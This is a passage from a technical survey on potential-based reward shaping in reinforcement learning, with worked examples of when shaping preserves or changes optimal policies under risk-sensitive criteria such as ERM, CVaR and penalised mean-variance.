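Boundedness matters because an unbounded potential can grow as fast as discounting shrinks it. Suppose an agent at 0 can walk right forever or left forever, and all rewards are zero. At γ = 0.9, let the potential be 10 × (0.9⁻ⁿ − 1) n steps to the right and zero everywhere to the left. The shaping term is then 1 for every step to the right, which adds 10 to the return for walking right and nothing for walking left.

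Klassen describes a grid world from the 1999 experiments that shows the normal case. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining reward. If the agent starts 18 squares away, Φ(s₀) = −22.5, and without discounting, shaping adds exactly 22.5 to the return of every episode that reaches the goal. Random slips change the length of the episode and the number of shaping bonuses and deductions the agent receives, but not their sum.

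### Static criteria

Shaping shifts each policy's return distribution by −Φ(s₀), so a static criterion that passes the test for constant shifts ranks policies as before. ERM, CVaR and penalised mean-variance all pass this test. The result holds for policies that randomise or depend on history, because the argument applies to each trajectory separately.

The safe-or-risky example needs a second step to show the cancellation. The agent receives its reward of 4, 10 or 0 on the first step and moves to a different state in each case. The second step gives no reward and leads to the end state. Let γ = 0.9 and let the potentials be 3 at the start, 0 after the safe action, 10 after the good result of the risky action, −20 after the bad result and 0 at the end.

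| Outcome | Shaped first reward | Shaped second reward | Shaped return | Original return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Risky, good result | 16 | −10 | 7 | 10 |
| Risky, bad result | −21 | 20 | −3 | 0 |

Shaping makes the risky action's first reward far more variable, but the second reward offsets the added variation. The safe action is now worth 1, while the risky one is worth 0.80 under ERM at β = 0.1 and 0.75 under both CVaR at α = 0.8 and penalised mean-variance at λ = 0.05. Every value has fallen by 3, so all three agents still choose the safe action.

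If adding a constant to every return can change which policy is optimal under a criterion, so can potential-based shaping. For example, a potential of 4 at the start state subtracts 4 from every return. This is the same shift that reversed the choice between the cautious and the risky action for an agent that maximises the mean return divided by its standard deviation.

Adding a constant b to every step's reward is a case of shaping, with the potential −b/(1 − γ) in every state. In tasks that never end, it therefore raises the return by b/(1 − γ). Shaping also explains why adding a constant causes trouble when episodes differ in length. If the added reward stops when the episode ends, the potential has to drop to zero there, and the final step would need a correction that a plain constant doesn't include.

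The cancellation also limits how much shaping can help with learning. Shaping has no effect on the CVaR gradient of Tamar and colleagues, because constant shifts cancel in it. Shaping can speed up methods that learn from intermediate rewards, such as those that estimate a value for every state, but even these methods don't need the potential in the rewards. As *Reward Shaping* notes, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding the potential to the initial Q-values brings the same advantages.

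### Nested criteria

The proof for static criteria doesn't cover nested ones, whose values under a given policy satisfy

v(s) = ρ( R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ),

where ρ is the one-step criterion. The shaped values should be v′(s) = v(s) − Φ(s). To check this, put the shaped reward and v′ into the right-hand side:

ρ( R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(v(s′) − Φ(s′)) )
= ρ( R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) − Φ(s) )
= ρ( R(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ) − Φ(s)
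= v(s) − Φ(s).

The potential of the next state is random, but it cancels separately for each possible s′ before ρ is applied, so the argument requires no special property of ρ for sums of random quantities. The only potential term left is Φ(s), which is a known constant once the agent is in s, so the third line needs only translation invariance. The same calculation holds for each action, so every action's value in s falls by Φ(s) and the ranking of actions doesn't change.

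For a fixed number of steps, applying this at each step from last to first proves the result, provided that the final potential is zero or the designer subtracts it from the final reward. *Reward Shaping* gives the same proof for expected cost, with the expectation in place of ρ. For a task that never ends, v′ must also be the only bounded solution of the shaped equation. This holds if γ < 1 and ρ is monotone as well as translation invariant, because an error of d in the next state's value then changes the current value by at most γd. ERM and CVaR have both properties. Penalised mean-variance isn't monotone, so its equation may have several solutions, although subtracting Φ still pairs each original solution with a shaped one.

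The earlier two-step gamble, on which static and nested CVaR differ, illustrates both results. Each step pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, without discounting. At α = 0.5, static CVaR is 5 and nested CVaR is 0. Let the potential be 2 at the start, 8 after a first-step win, −6 after a first-step loss and 0 at the end.

- After a win, the last step now pays 2 or −8, so its nested value is −8. After a loss it pays 16 or 6, so its value is 6.
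- The first step pays 16 for a win and −8 for a loss. Adding the later values gives 8 and −2, and the worst half is −2.
- The four equally likely totals are 18, 8, 8 and −2. The worst half averages 3, which is the static CVaR.

Both values have fallen by 2, the potential of the start state.

Many risk-sensitive learners follow neither scheme. At each state they estimate the distribution of the whole remaining return for every action and choose the action with the best criterion value. *Distributional Reward Shaping* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee) shows that shaping also preserves these choices for any criterion that changes by c when a constant c is added to the return. The guarantee can fail if the potential is itself random rather than an ordinary number.

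They also suggest using the criterion value of the best action in each state as the potential for such agents. Every best action then has a shaped value of zero, and every other action has a negative one. In the one-decision example under ERM at β = 0.1, the start potential would be 4, so the safe action would be worth 0 and the risky one −0.20. A designer who knew these values exactly would not need to train the agent, but an estimate from a similar task may still be useful.

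### Policies that track accumulated reward

CVaR agents often need an augmented state that includes the reward received so far. Shaping changes this running total, so it isn't obvious that the same policies remain available. Let

C_t = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹r_{t−1}

be the discounted total before step t. The cancellation works for any part of a trajectory that begins at the start, as Skalse and colleagues state in a lemma, so the shaped total is

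C′_t = C_t + γᵗΦ(s_t) − Φ(s₀).

An agent that knows the start state, the current state and the time can recover C_t from C′_t and vice versa. So every policy that uses the original total has a counterpart that uses the shaped total and takes the same actions in the same situations.

Some CVaR planners store the distance to a target return η instead of the total. Measured in rewards of the current step, this distance is b_t = (η − C_t)/γᵗ. Shaping lowers the best η by Φ(s₀), and substituting both changes gives

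b′_t = b_t − Φ(s_t).

In this form the conversion requires only the potential of the current state.

An agent that applies its old rule to the shaped totals can behave differently. Suppose the second step of the two-step gamble is optional, and a policy takes it only if the total so far is at least 5. This policy gambles again only after a win. Now let the potentials be 2 at the start, −6 after a win and 8 after a loss. The shaped totals are 2 after a win and 6 after a loss, so the unconverted rule gambles again only after a loss.

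A policy that receives the running total but not the state can't undo the shift that shaping adds to it, because the shift depends on the state. A planner that rounds totals to a grid will round shaped totals differently, so its approximate answer may change even though the exact one doesn't. The simplest remedy is to give the policy the unshaped total and use shaped rewards only for learning updates.

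### Whether any other addition is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the transitions, adding any reward that is not potential-based may make an optimal policy suboptimal in some MDP. Their theorem concerns expected return, but the converse carries over to risk-sensitive criteria if every such reward can do this in a deterministic environment. There, each route has only one possible return c, and ERM, CVaR and penalised mean-variance all give it the value c, just as expected return does.

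Deterministic environments are enough. Let F(s, s′) be the added reward and suppose that γ < 1. Pick any state e, and let L(s) be the discounted sum of F along the route that goes directly from s to e and stays there. A detour through s′ collects F(s, s′) + γL(s′) instead. If the detour always collects the same amount as the direct route, then

F(s, s′) = L(s) − γL(s′),

which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −L. So if F is not potential-based, some detour collects a different amount from the direct route.

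We can now build an environment that starts in s, where one action leads directly to e, another leads there through s′, and all the original rewards are zero. Both routes return 0, so both are optimal. After the designer adds F, both returns are still certain but one is lower, so that route is no longer optimal under any of the criteria. The same comparison works when s, s′ and e are not all different, although those cases involve loops. It also works for an addition that depends on the action, if we compare two actions that lead from s to the same next state.

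Jenner and colleagues prove a stronger converse for expected return. Shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as in a grid world where the agent can't jump between distant squares but the designer doesn't know where the walls are. They assume that whenever a state has two possible next states, two different actions could lead to them. Their proof also uses deterministic transitions. It draws the start state at random from all states, but for a risk-sensitive agent we can remove this randomness by fixing the start at the state where the two routes divide.

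If chance alone determines the next state, the condition fails, and a reward change that preserves a risk-neutral agent's optimal policy can alter a risk-sensitive agent's. In a variant of the earlier example, a coin determines whether the agent gets to choose between the safe and the risky action, and heads initially gives a reward of 0. Adding 20 to the reward for heads raises every policy's expected return by the same amount, whatever the coin's bias, so it never changes a risk-neutral agent's optimal policy. With a fair coin, it affects the other agents as follows.

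| Criterion | Safe, before | Risky, before | Safe, after | Risky, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 10.00 | 10.63 |
| Penalised mean-variance, λ = 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.56 | 8.80 | 9.06 |

Both agents switch to the risky action. An ERM agent doesn't, because the result of heads can't affect an expected-utility agent's choice.

The converse applies to additions that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended shaping to potentials that change with time, where the addition is γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). Under the same conditions on the final term, the discounted sum of these additions still reduces to −Φ(s₀, 0), so these potentials also preserve the optimal policies of a risk-sensitive agent.

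Potentials that depend on the action can change which action is optimal, because the shaping terms sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which varies with the first action. If the potential is −1 for the risky action at the start and zero elsewhere, the risky action returns 11 or 1 and its ERM rises from 3.80 to 4.80, above the safe action's 4. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced such potentials in 2003 and had the agent add Φ(s, a) back when comparing actions. Gimelfarb and colleagues extend this correction to risk-sensitive agents.

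### Which changes shift and scale every return

In a fixed environment, combinations of positive scaling and shaping include almost every reward change that gives G′ = cG − k, with the same c > 0 and k for all trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove this for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon and γ between 0 and 1. They call a potential k-initial if it equals k at every possible start state. Every potential is k-initial for some k when the start state is fixed, but if the start is random, unequal start potentials shift the returns of different trajectories by different amounts.

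Their proof begins with changes that lower every return by k. Take any state s that the agent can reach after n steps, and compare the original and changed rewards on whatever follows. The whole trajectory loses k. The first n steps account for a fixed part of that loss, so the remaining loss, divided by γⁿ, must be the same for every continuation from s. Call it Φ(s). At a start state n is zero, so Φ(s) = k. For a single transition from s to s′, the loss from s equals the loss on that step plus γ times the loss from s′:

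Φ(s) = R(s, a, s′) − R′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′).

Rearranging gives R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is k-initial shaping. The argument doesn't apply to transitions the agent never reaches, so their rewards can change in any way.

By Theorem 3.7, if two reward functions agree on the return of each possible trajectory from a start state, they differ only by shaping with k = 0 and changes to unreachable transitions. By Theorem 3.12, two reward functions give the same ranking of all lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) by expected return exactly when they differ only by k-initial shaping, positive scaling and changes to unreachable transitions. The return acts as a utility function over trajectories, and ranking lotteries by expected utility determines the utility function up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

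Theorem 3.12 covers all lotteries, including many that no policy could produce in the environment. If we compare only the lotteries that policies can produce, successor redistribution can also preserve the ranking by expected return, but it doesn't change all returns in the same way.

Under CVaR, other coherent measures, and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, both k-initial shaping and positive scaling preserve optimal policies. Under ERM and penalised mean-variance, the shaping preserves them for every k, but scaling by c can change them unless the designer also divides β or λ by c. In the one-decision example, halving the rewards made the ERM and penalised mean-variance agents switch to the risky action. Adding shaping does not prevent the switch, but doubling β and λ does.

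When the criterion is mean return divided by its standard deviation, scaling the rewards preserves optimal policies, but shaping is guaranteed to do so only if k = 0. Shaping under quadratic utility also requires k = 0 unless the designer adjusts the utility's coefficient. Setting the potential to zero at every start state is therefore a sensible default, because it leaves every return unchanged and so preserves optimal policies under any criterion based on the return distribution.

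The same classification determines when a learned reward function is good enough for a risk-sensitive agent. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare complete trajectories, with a known error rate that rises as the returns get closer. With unlimited data, these comparisons identify the reward up to k-initial shaping and unreachable transitions, so any reward function that fits them gives an ERM, CVaR or penalised mean-variance agent the right optimal policies in that environment. If the error rate is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards. The scale doesn't affect a CVaR agent's optimal policies, but without it an ERM agent's effective risk aversion is undetermined.

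## Cases in which shaping changes the risk-sensitive choice

Shaping lowers every return by the same constant only if every start state has the same potential, the potential is not random, and no final potential is left over. The criterion must also depend only on the distribution of returns. A leftover final potential can change any agent's optimal policies, including a risk-neutral agent's. Breaking any of the other conditions can change the optimal policies of a risk-sensitive agent but not those of a risk-neutral one.

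### Random start states

Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return, so returns from start states with different potentials shift by different amounts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) therefore limits its guarantee that shaping preserves the ordering of policies to a fixed initial state.

Suppose the agent starts at A or B with equal probability. The return from B is always 5. At A, the agent chooses between the safe action, which returns 4, and the risky one, which returns 10 or 0. Let Φ(A) = 20 and Φ(B) = 0. Shaping then lowers every return from A by 20 and does not change returns from B.

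| Criterion | Safe, before | Risky, before | Safe, after | Risky, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4.50 | 5.00 | −5.50 | −5.00 |
| ERM, β = 0.1 | 4.49 | 4.38 | −10.22 | −10.40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.50 | −16.00 | −15.00 |
| Penalised mean-variance, λ = 0.05 | 4.49 | 4.38 | −11.01 | −10.63 |

The CVaR and mean-variance agents switch from the safe action to the risky one, while the other two keep their choices.

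**Expected return** falls by 10, the average potential of the start states, for both actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the drop equals this average for any distribution of start states by writing the decision problem as a linear program. Its variables are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The shaping terms reduce to minus the average start potential, which doesn't depend on these variables, so no policy can affect it.

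The **CVaR** choice changes because shaping alters which trajectories are in the worst half. Before shaping, the worst half under the risky action contains the zero-return trajectories from A and half of the trajectories from B. After shaping, it contains every trajectory from A and none from B. CVaR then equals the mean return from A, which is higher under the risky action, so that action becomes optimal.

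The choice switches when Φ(A) exceeds Φ(B) by more than 3. If Φ(A) is lower than Φ(B) by 5 or more, no shaped return from A is worse than those from B. Both actions then have the same CVaR, so the agent is indifferent between them.

The earlier proof fails here because the formula uses the same target η for all start states. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) describes static CVaR planning as two nested searches, an inner one for the best policy given a fixed target and an outer one for the best target. Comparing the shaped return G − Φ(s₀) with η is the same as comparing G with η + Φ(s₀), so the effective target is 20 higher for returns from A than for returns from B. With a single start state, the outer search would offset the shift by lowering η by Φ(s₀), but no single change to η can offset different shifts for A and B.

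**Penalised mean-variance** changes through a covariance. Let m(s₀) be a policy's expected return from start state s₀. Shaping changes the policy's value by

−E[Φ(s₀)] − λ Var[Φ(s₀)] + 2λ Cov[m(s₀), Φ(s₀)].

The first two terms are the same for every policy. The third favours policies that earn more from start states with high potentials. In the example it is −0.5 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, which outweighs the safe action's original lead of 0.11. The agent switches to the risky action when Φ(A) exceeds Φ(B) by more than 4.5.

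### Why ERM keeps its optimal policies

For ERM, each start state contributes a separate term to the expected exponential. Writing μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the shaped problem has

E[exp(−βG′)] = Σ μ(s) exp(βΦ(s)) E[exp(−βG) | s₀ = s].

Shaping multiplies each start state's term by the positive weight exp(βΦ(s)). In the example, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 on A and 1 on B. An agent that can choose its behaviour separately for each start state minimises the sum by minimising each term. A positive weight doesn't change which behaviour minimises a term, so the agent's optimal policies stay the same.

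The ranking of the other policies can still change, because the weights determine how much a loss from one start counts against a gain from another. Suppose policy P returns 4 from A and 2 from B, while policy Q returns 3 from A and 4 from B. At β = 0.1, Q is better before shaping, with an ERM of 3.49 against 2.95. After shaping with the earlier potentials, P is better, with −10.60 against −11.22. A policy that returns 4 from both starts beats P and Q both before and after shaping.

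The optimal policy can also change if the agent must use a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every visit to a state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that risk-averse objectives may require non-stationary policies, since the value of a gamble can depend on the reward received so far. Discounting creates a similar need for an ERM agent, because the rewards in a later gamble are discounted more.

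To see the effect, let γ = 0.5 and suppose that B now leads to A after one step without reward. An agent that starts at A prefers the safe action there, 4 against 3.80. An agent that starts at B reaches the same choice with all payments halved, so it prefers the risky action, 2.19 against 2. A policy that depends on time can take the better action in both cases, whatever the potentials. A stationary policy has to pick one action for A:

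- Without shaping, the risky action is slightly better overall, with an ERM of 2.96 against 2.95.
- With Φ(A) = 20 and Φ(B) = 0, the safe action is better, at −10.60 against −10.74.

### Remedies for random starts

The simplest fix is a k-initial potential, which has the same value at every possible start state. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are both 20, every return falls by 20 and all four agents keep their original choices. The designer can still choose any potential for the other states.

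A potential based on distance can meet this condition if it is normalised. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, train agents to cross small grid worlds whose layout changes in every episode. Their potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it equals −1 at the start of every episode, however long the route is.

A designer who wants to keep unequal start potentials can also add Φ(s₀) to the first reward. This cancels the −Φ(s₀) in the shaped return and leaves every return unchanged. Adding a dummy state with a fixed potential before the random start has nearly the same effect, but with discounting, the extra step multiplies every return by γ. This doesn't change which policy is optimal under CVaR, but compensating for it requires dividing β by γ for ERM, or λ by γ for penalised mean-variance.

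The designer can also apply the criterion to each start state separately. At A alone, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 4 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, and shaping lowers both by 20, so their order stays the same. Nested criteria and learners that score the remaining return from each state already work this way, so random starts don't change the choice of action.

Separate scoring is a different objective, though, and it can favour a different policy even without shaping. In the earlier coin example with 20 on heads, static CVaR at α = 0.8 favours the risky action when computed over both results of the coin, but the safe action when computed over tails alone. Separate scoring makes sense if the designer cares only about the risk that remains once the start is known.

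### Final potentials

If an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent's actions can influence.

Grześ gives a deterministic example. One action leads to a terminal state with reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other leads to a terminal state with reward 100 and potential 10. The current state's potential is 0, so the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first is larger when γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1). Because both returns are certain, ERM, CVaR and penalised mean-variance agents then choose the first action, as a risk-neutral agent does, and receive an unshaped reward of 0 instead of 100.

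In earlier work, Grześ had proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final transition, but the leftover term then becomes γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}), which depends on the second-to-last state instead of the last. The 2017 paper instead sets the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. Ng, Harada and Russell had dealt with shaping rewards for actions taken *in* goal states, but not with the potential of the goal states themselves, which affects the reward for entering them. Skalse and colleagues include zero potential at terminal states in their definition of a potential function. Bahrpeyma adds that an algorithm that learns its potential must impose this condition explicitly, because learning won't necessarily produce it.

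#### Equal but nonzero final potentials

Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential C is enough to preserve the optimal policy when there is no discounting, as Grześ also shows. With discounting, shaping leaves a term γᴺC in the return, which depends on the episode length N. For C = 20 and γ = 0.9, this term is 14.58 after 3 steps and 10.63 after 6, so shaping favours the shorter route.

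If the episode length is random, so is the leftover term. Suppose one policy always finishes in 3 steps and another finishes in 1 or 5 with equal chance, and the two are tied before shaping because both have a discounted return of 4. With C = 20, the fixed-length policy gains 14.58, while the random-length policy gains 18 or 11.81, an average of 14.90. A risk-neutral agent now prefers the random-length policy, but an agent using penalised mean-variance with λ = 0.05 values that policy's gain at only 14.43 and prefers the fixed-length one.

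Final potentials can also mislead risk-sensitive agents without affecting a risk-neutral one. In the one-decision example without discounting, suppose the final potential is −3 after the risky action's good result, 3 after its bad result, and 0 after the safe action. The risky action then returns 7 or 3 instead of 10 or 0. Its mean is still 5, so the risk-neutral agent's choice does not change. But its value rises to 4.80 under ERM at β = 0.1, to 4.50 under CVaR at α = 0.8 and to 4.80 under penalised mean-variance at λ = 0.05. These values all exceed the safe action's 4, so all three risk-sensitive agents switch to the risky action.

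#### Episodes that stop at a time limit

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the last state visited depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return over a limited horizon differs from maximising the original return. Grześ's rule applies here too, so the state where the episode stops needs zero potential for that trajectory, even if other trajectories pass through it and use its normal potential.

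The leftover's effect depends on the discount factor, the time limit and the size of the potential. In the grid worlds of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, γ is 0.99 and the limit is 324 steps, so γ³²⁴ is about 0.04. They show that shaping changes the difference between two policies' expected returns by at most twice this factor times the largest absolute potential. For potentials between −1 and 0, this bound is about 0.08.

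The same bound holds for ERM and CVaR. Apart from the common shift, shaping changes each return by at most ε. Both criteria are monotone, and adding a constant to every return changes them by that constant. Beyond the common shift, shaping therefore changes each policy's value by at most ε and the difference between two policies by at most 2ε. Penalised mean-variance isn't monotone, so its bound also depends on how variable the returns are. The change that remains after the common shift is proportional to Φ, so it would be much larger for a potential measured in hundreds instead of fractions.

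The correct treatment also depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the task really ends there, zero potential is right. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, many algorithms add an estimate of the value V(s_T) that the agent would have gone on to collect, a step known as bootstrapping. In the shaped problem this estimate should be V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so the total correction at the end is

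γᵀΦ(s_T) + γᵀ( V(s_T) − Φ(s_T) ) = γᵀV(s_T).

When a time limit cuts an episode off at step T, the potential cancels only if the program leaves Φ(s_T) at its normal value. Setting it to zero while bootstrapping from shaped values introduces an error of −γᵀΦ(s_T). A static risk-sensitive agent must also bootstrap from the whole distribution of remaining returns, because a single average doesn't capture the risk beyond the time limit.

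Planners that search only a few steps ahead have a similar problem. According to Grześ, shaping in such planners needs a nonzero final potential, because the leftover term reflects rewards beyond the search depth. Suppose the search stops just before the gamble, and the final potential there is 5, the gamble's mean. The planner then scores the gamble as a certain 5 and chooses it over a certain 4, although the gamble's ERM value is 3.80.

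#### A side effect of zero terminal potentials

Setting the potential to zero in terminal states preserves the optimal policy, but it can make dangerous behaviour more common during training. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials are negative everywhere except in terminal states, so entering any terminal state, including lava, earns a shaping bonus. When the potential is based on straight-line distance, a step into lava from halfway along the route earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

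The discounted bonuses add up to the same amount over an episode whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so entering lava is never optimal. Early in training, however, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths. Raising the potential by 1 in all non-terminal states would remove the bonus for entering lava, but it would also reduce the reward for the final step into the goal. Preserving the optimal policy is therefore not enough to limit harm during training.

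### Per-step variance

The criterion E[R] − λ Var[R] penalises the variance of R, the reward at a randomly chosen step. Shaping can change which policy is optimal under this criterion, even in a deterministic environment.

Suppose one route gives rewards of 0, 0 and 3, and another gives 0.9 at each of three steps, with no discounting and equal weight on each step. The first route has a mean reward of 1 and a variance of 2, so at λ = 0.2 it scores 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The second has no variance and scores 0.9, so the agent takes it. Now suppose the first route's two intermediate states have potentials of 1 and 2, and every other state has a potential of 0. The shaping terms on the first route are 1, 1 and −2, which change its rewards to 1, 1 and 1. It now has no variance and scores 1, while the second route still scores 0.9, so the agent switches to the first.

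A risk-neutral agent takes the first route in both cases, because shaping leaves that route's mean at 1. An agent that uses the variance of the return also takes the first route, because that variance is zero for both routes.

A designer can smooth any deterministic, undiscounted route in this way. If the average reward per step is m and the agent has collected C_t after t steps, a potential of tm − C_t makes every shaped reward equal to m. Other potentials can add any amount of variance. If two routes share no intermediate states, suitable potentials can therefore make the agent choose either one, whatever their original rewards.

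*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward volatility, the variance of per-step rewards, as a risk measure. It gives an example of two deterministic policies that both have an average reward of zero, but have volatilities of 1/γ and 100/γ. The policy with the higher volatility receives rewards that alternate between −10 and 10/γ. If the state reached after the −10 reward has a potential of 10/γ and the other state has a potential of 0, both shaped rewards are zero, and so is this policy's volatility.

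Bisi and colleagues use per-step variance because it is sensitive to timing. A bank, for example, may need to limit its daily losses even if it expects to recover them later. Luo and colleagues object that per-step variance is a poor substitute for the variance of the return. Shaping is a problem on either view, because a potential that smooths the training rewards does not smooth the bank's actual profits.

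This can be avoided by computing the variance penalty from the original rewards and adding shaping afterwards. With the centre y held fixed, as in mean-variance policy iteration, the penalty changes each reward r to r − λ(r − y)², and the agent maximises the ordinary average of these modified rewards. Adding a shaping term to them therefore preserves the optimal policy under the same conditions as for a risk-neutral agent. With y = 1, the modified rewards on the first route are −0.2, −0.2 and 2.2. Adding shaping terms of 1, 1 and −2 gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 with or without shaping, so the agent still prefers the second route. Shaping the rewards before applying the penalty would give an average of 1, as before.

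Reward normalisation can create a related problem for criteria that depend only on the return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that shaping changes the scale of training rewards, and that their software divides rewards by a running estimate of that scale. Shaping can therefore change the effective risk aversion of an ERM agent with a fixed β. Computing the scale from unshaped rewards prevents this.

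### Potentials that are themselves random

Gimelfarb and colleagues study shaping in which the potential of each state is a distribution of returns instead of a number. The distribution might come from a doctor who describes the possible results of a treatment, or from another agent that has learned return distributions for a similar task. They prove that an agent that maximises expected return keeps its optimal policies if the program makes a new, independent draw each time it uses the potential. Whether a risk-sensitive agent keeps its optimal policies depends on how the program draws the potential and on how the draws relate to the agent's own returns.

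Shaping adds the potential of each intermediate state when the agent enters it and subtracts the potential when the agent leaves. If the potential is random and the program draws it afresh each time, the two values may not cancel. Suppose one route returns 4 for certain but passes through a state whose potential is 10 or 0 with equal chance. Without discounting, fresh draws add 10, 0 or −10 to the return with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected return is still 4, but the route is worth 1.60 under ERM at β = 0.1, and 1.50 under both CVaR at α = 0.8 and penalised mean-variance at λ = 0.05. An agent using any of these three objectives would therefore prefer a different route that returns 3 for certain and has fixed potentials.

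If each state's potential is drawn once per episode, the potentials cancel again and the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀). But Φ(s₀) is now random, so it can offset the risk of one action more than that of another. The table shows the one-decision example with a start potential of 10 or 0, each with probability 1/2.

| Start potential | ERM: safe | ERM: risky | CVaR: safe | CVaR: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
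| None | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Independent of the risky action's result | −2.20 | −2.40 | −2.25 | −2.50 |
| 10 when the risky action would pay 10 | −2.20 | 0.00 | −2.25 | 0.00 |
| 10 when the risky action would pay 0 | −2.20 | −4.34 | −2.25 | −2.50 |

In the third row, subtracting the potential cancels all the variation in the risky action's return and makes the safe action's return vary, so both agents switch actions. Gimelfarb and colleagues describe this as diversification between two lotteries, the agent's return and the expert's advice. A risk-neutral agent prefers the risky action in every row.

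#### Independence and perfect dependence

Gimelfarb and colleagues give two cases in which a random potential is harmless. Both depend on additivity, meaning the value of a sum equals the sum of the values.

In the first case, the potential is independent of the return and the agent uses entropic utility, the paper's name for a form of ERM that also allows risk-seeking. The expected exponential of a sum of independent variables is the product of their expected exponentials, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action by the same amount, which is 6.20 in the table's second row. A weighted average of ERM values at different levels of β is additive in the same way. Penalised mean-variance is also additive, because the variances of independent variables add up, but it isn't monotone, so the paper's analysis doesn't cover it.

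Shaping can change a CVaR agent's choice even when the potential is independent of the risky action's result. The agent keeps its choice in the second row, but if the potential is 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, still independent of that result, the safe action's CVaR is −6 and the risky action's is −5, so the agent switches.

The second case concerns comonotone variables, which always rise and fall together, and an agent that uses tail value-at-risk, the mean of the highest returns. This measure is additive for comonotone variables, as is CVaR, its counterpart for the lowest returns. But the condition in the paper adds the potential to the return, while shaping subtracts it, so the return has to rise and fall with the *negative* of the potential for shaping to be harmless. It does in the table's fourth row, where both CVaR values fall by 6.25. In the third row, the return rises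 and falls with the potential, and the CVaR agent changes its choice.

#### Two limits of the analysis

Gimelfarb and colleagues assume that the agent's criterion is superadditive, meaning that a sum is worth at least as much as its parts valued separately, and they claim that entropic utility has this property. Risk-averse entropic utility doesn't, because two identical copies of the risky action are worth less together than separately. Risk-seeking entropic utility doesn't either. For example, a gamble and its exact opposite add up to a certain zero, but their separate values add up to more than zero. The error doesn't affect the result for independent potentials, because that calculation doesn't use superadditivity.

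Their agent also chooses greedily, in each state taking the action whose remaining return has the best criterion value. Greedy choice does not generally maximise the static criterion. In the coin example, a greedy CVaR agent at α = 0.8 takes the safe action after tails, although the risky action would give the whole plan a higher static CVaR.

Static CVaR has no recursive decomposition in the original decision process (Muni et al.). A proof that shaping preserves greedy choices therefore doesn't show that shaping preserves the static optimum.

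#### Replacing the distribution with a number

As a remedy, Gimelfarb and colleagues propose applying the agent's own criterion to the advice and using the resulting number as the potential. If the advice for a state is an even chance of 10 or 0, the potential is 3.80 for the ERM agent and 3.75 for the CVaR agent. This preserves the greedy agent's choices without assuming anything about how the advice relates to the agent's returns, and it avoids having to combine distributions at every step.

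The same number works for a static agent if the potential also meets the conditions on start and final states. In the one-decision example, a start potential of 3.75 lowers the safe action's CVaR to 0.25 and the risky action's to 0, so the agent still chooses the safe action. With several possible starts, different advice for each would again produce unequal potentials, and the designer would need to make them equal or cancel the difference through the first step's reward.

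## Reward changes that preserve averages but not risk

Successor redistribution moves reward between trajectories by raising the reward for some next states and lowering it for others, while keeping the mean reward for each state-action pair fixed. It never changes a policy's expected return, but it can add or remove any amount of risk. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, moves reward between the steps of a trajectory, so under the right conditions it changes every return by the same amount.

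### Why expected return ignores redistribution

Skalse and colleagues define successor redistribution as any change from R₁ to R₂ such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. The condition depends on the environment's transition probabilities. If an action has only one possible next state, its reward cannot change at all.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. It satisfies

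Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′)] + γE[Q(S′, A′)],

where A′ is the policy's action in S′. The reward enters this equation only through its mean, so redistribution leaves Q unchanged. Conversely, solving the equation for E[R(s, a, S′)] recovers every mean reward from Q, so any change to a mean also changes Q. A Q-function therefore determines the reward function up to successor redistribution and no further. The same redistributions leave unchanged anything that an algorithm computes from Q-functions alone, including the risk-neutral optimal policies.

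In the safe-or-risky example, the risky action leads to one of two equally likely next states, with rewards of 10 and 0. Redistribution can change these to 5 + x and 5 − x for any x. The risky action's value then becomes

- 5 under expected return
- 5 − 10 log cosh(0.1x) under ERM at β = 0.1
- 5 − 0.25|x| under CVaR at α = 0.8
- 5 − 0.05x² under penalised mean-variance at λ = 0.05.

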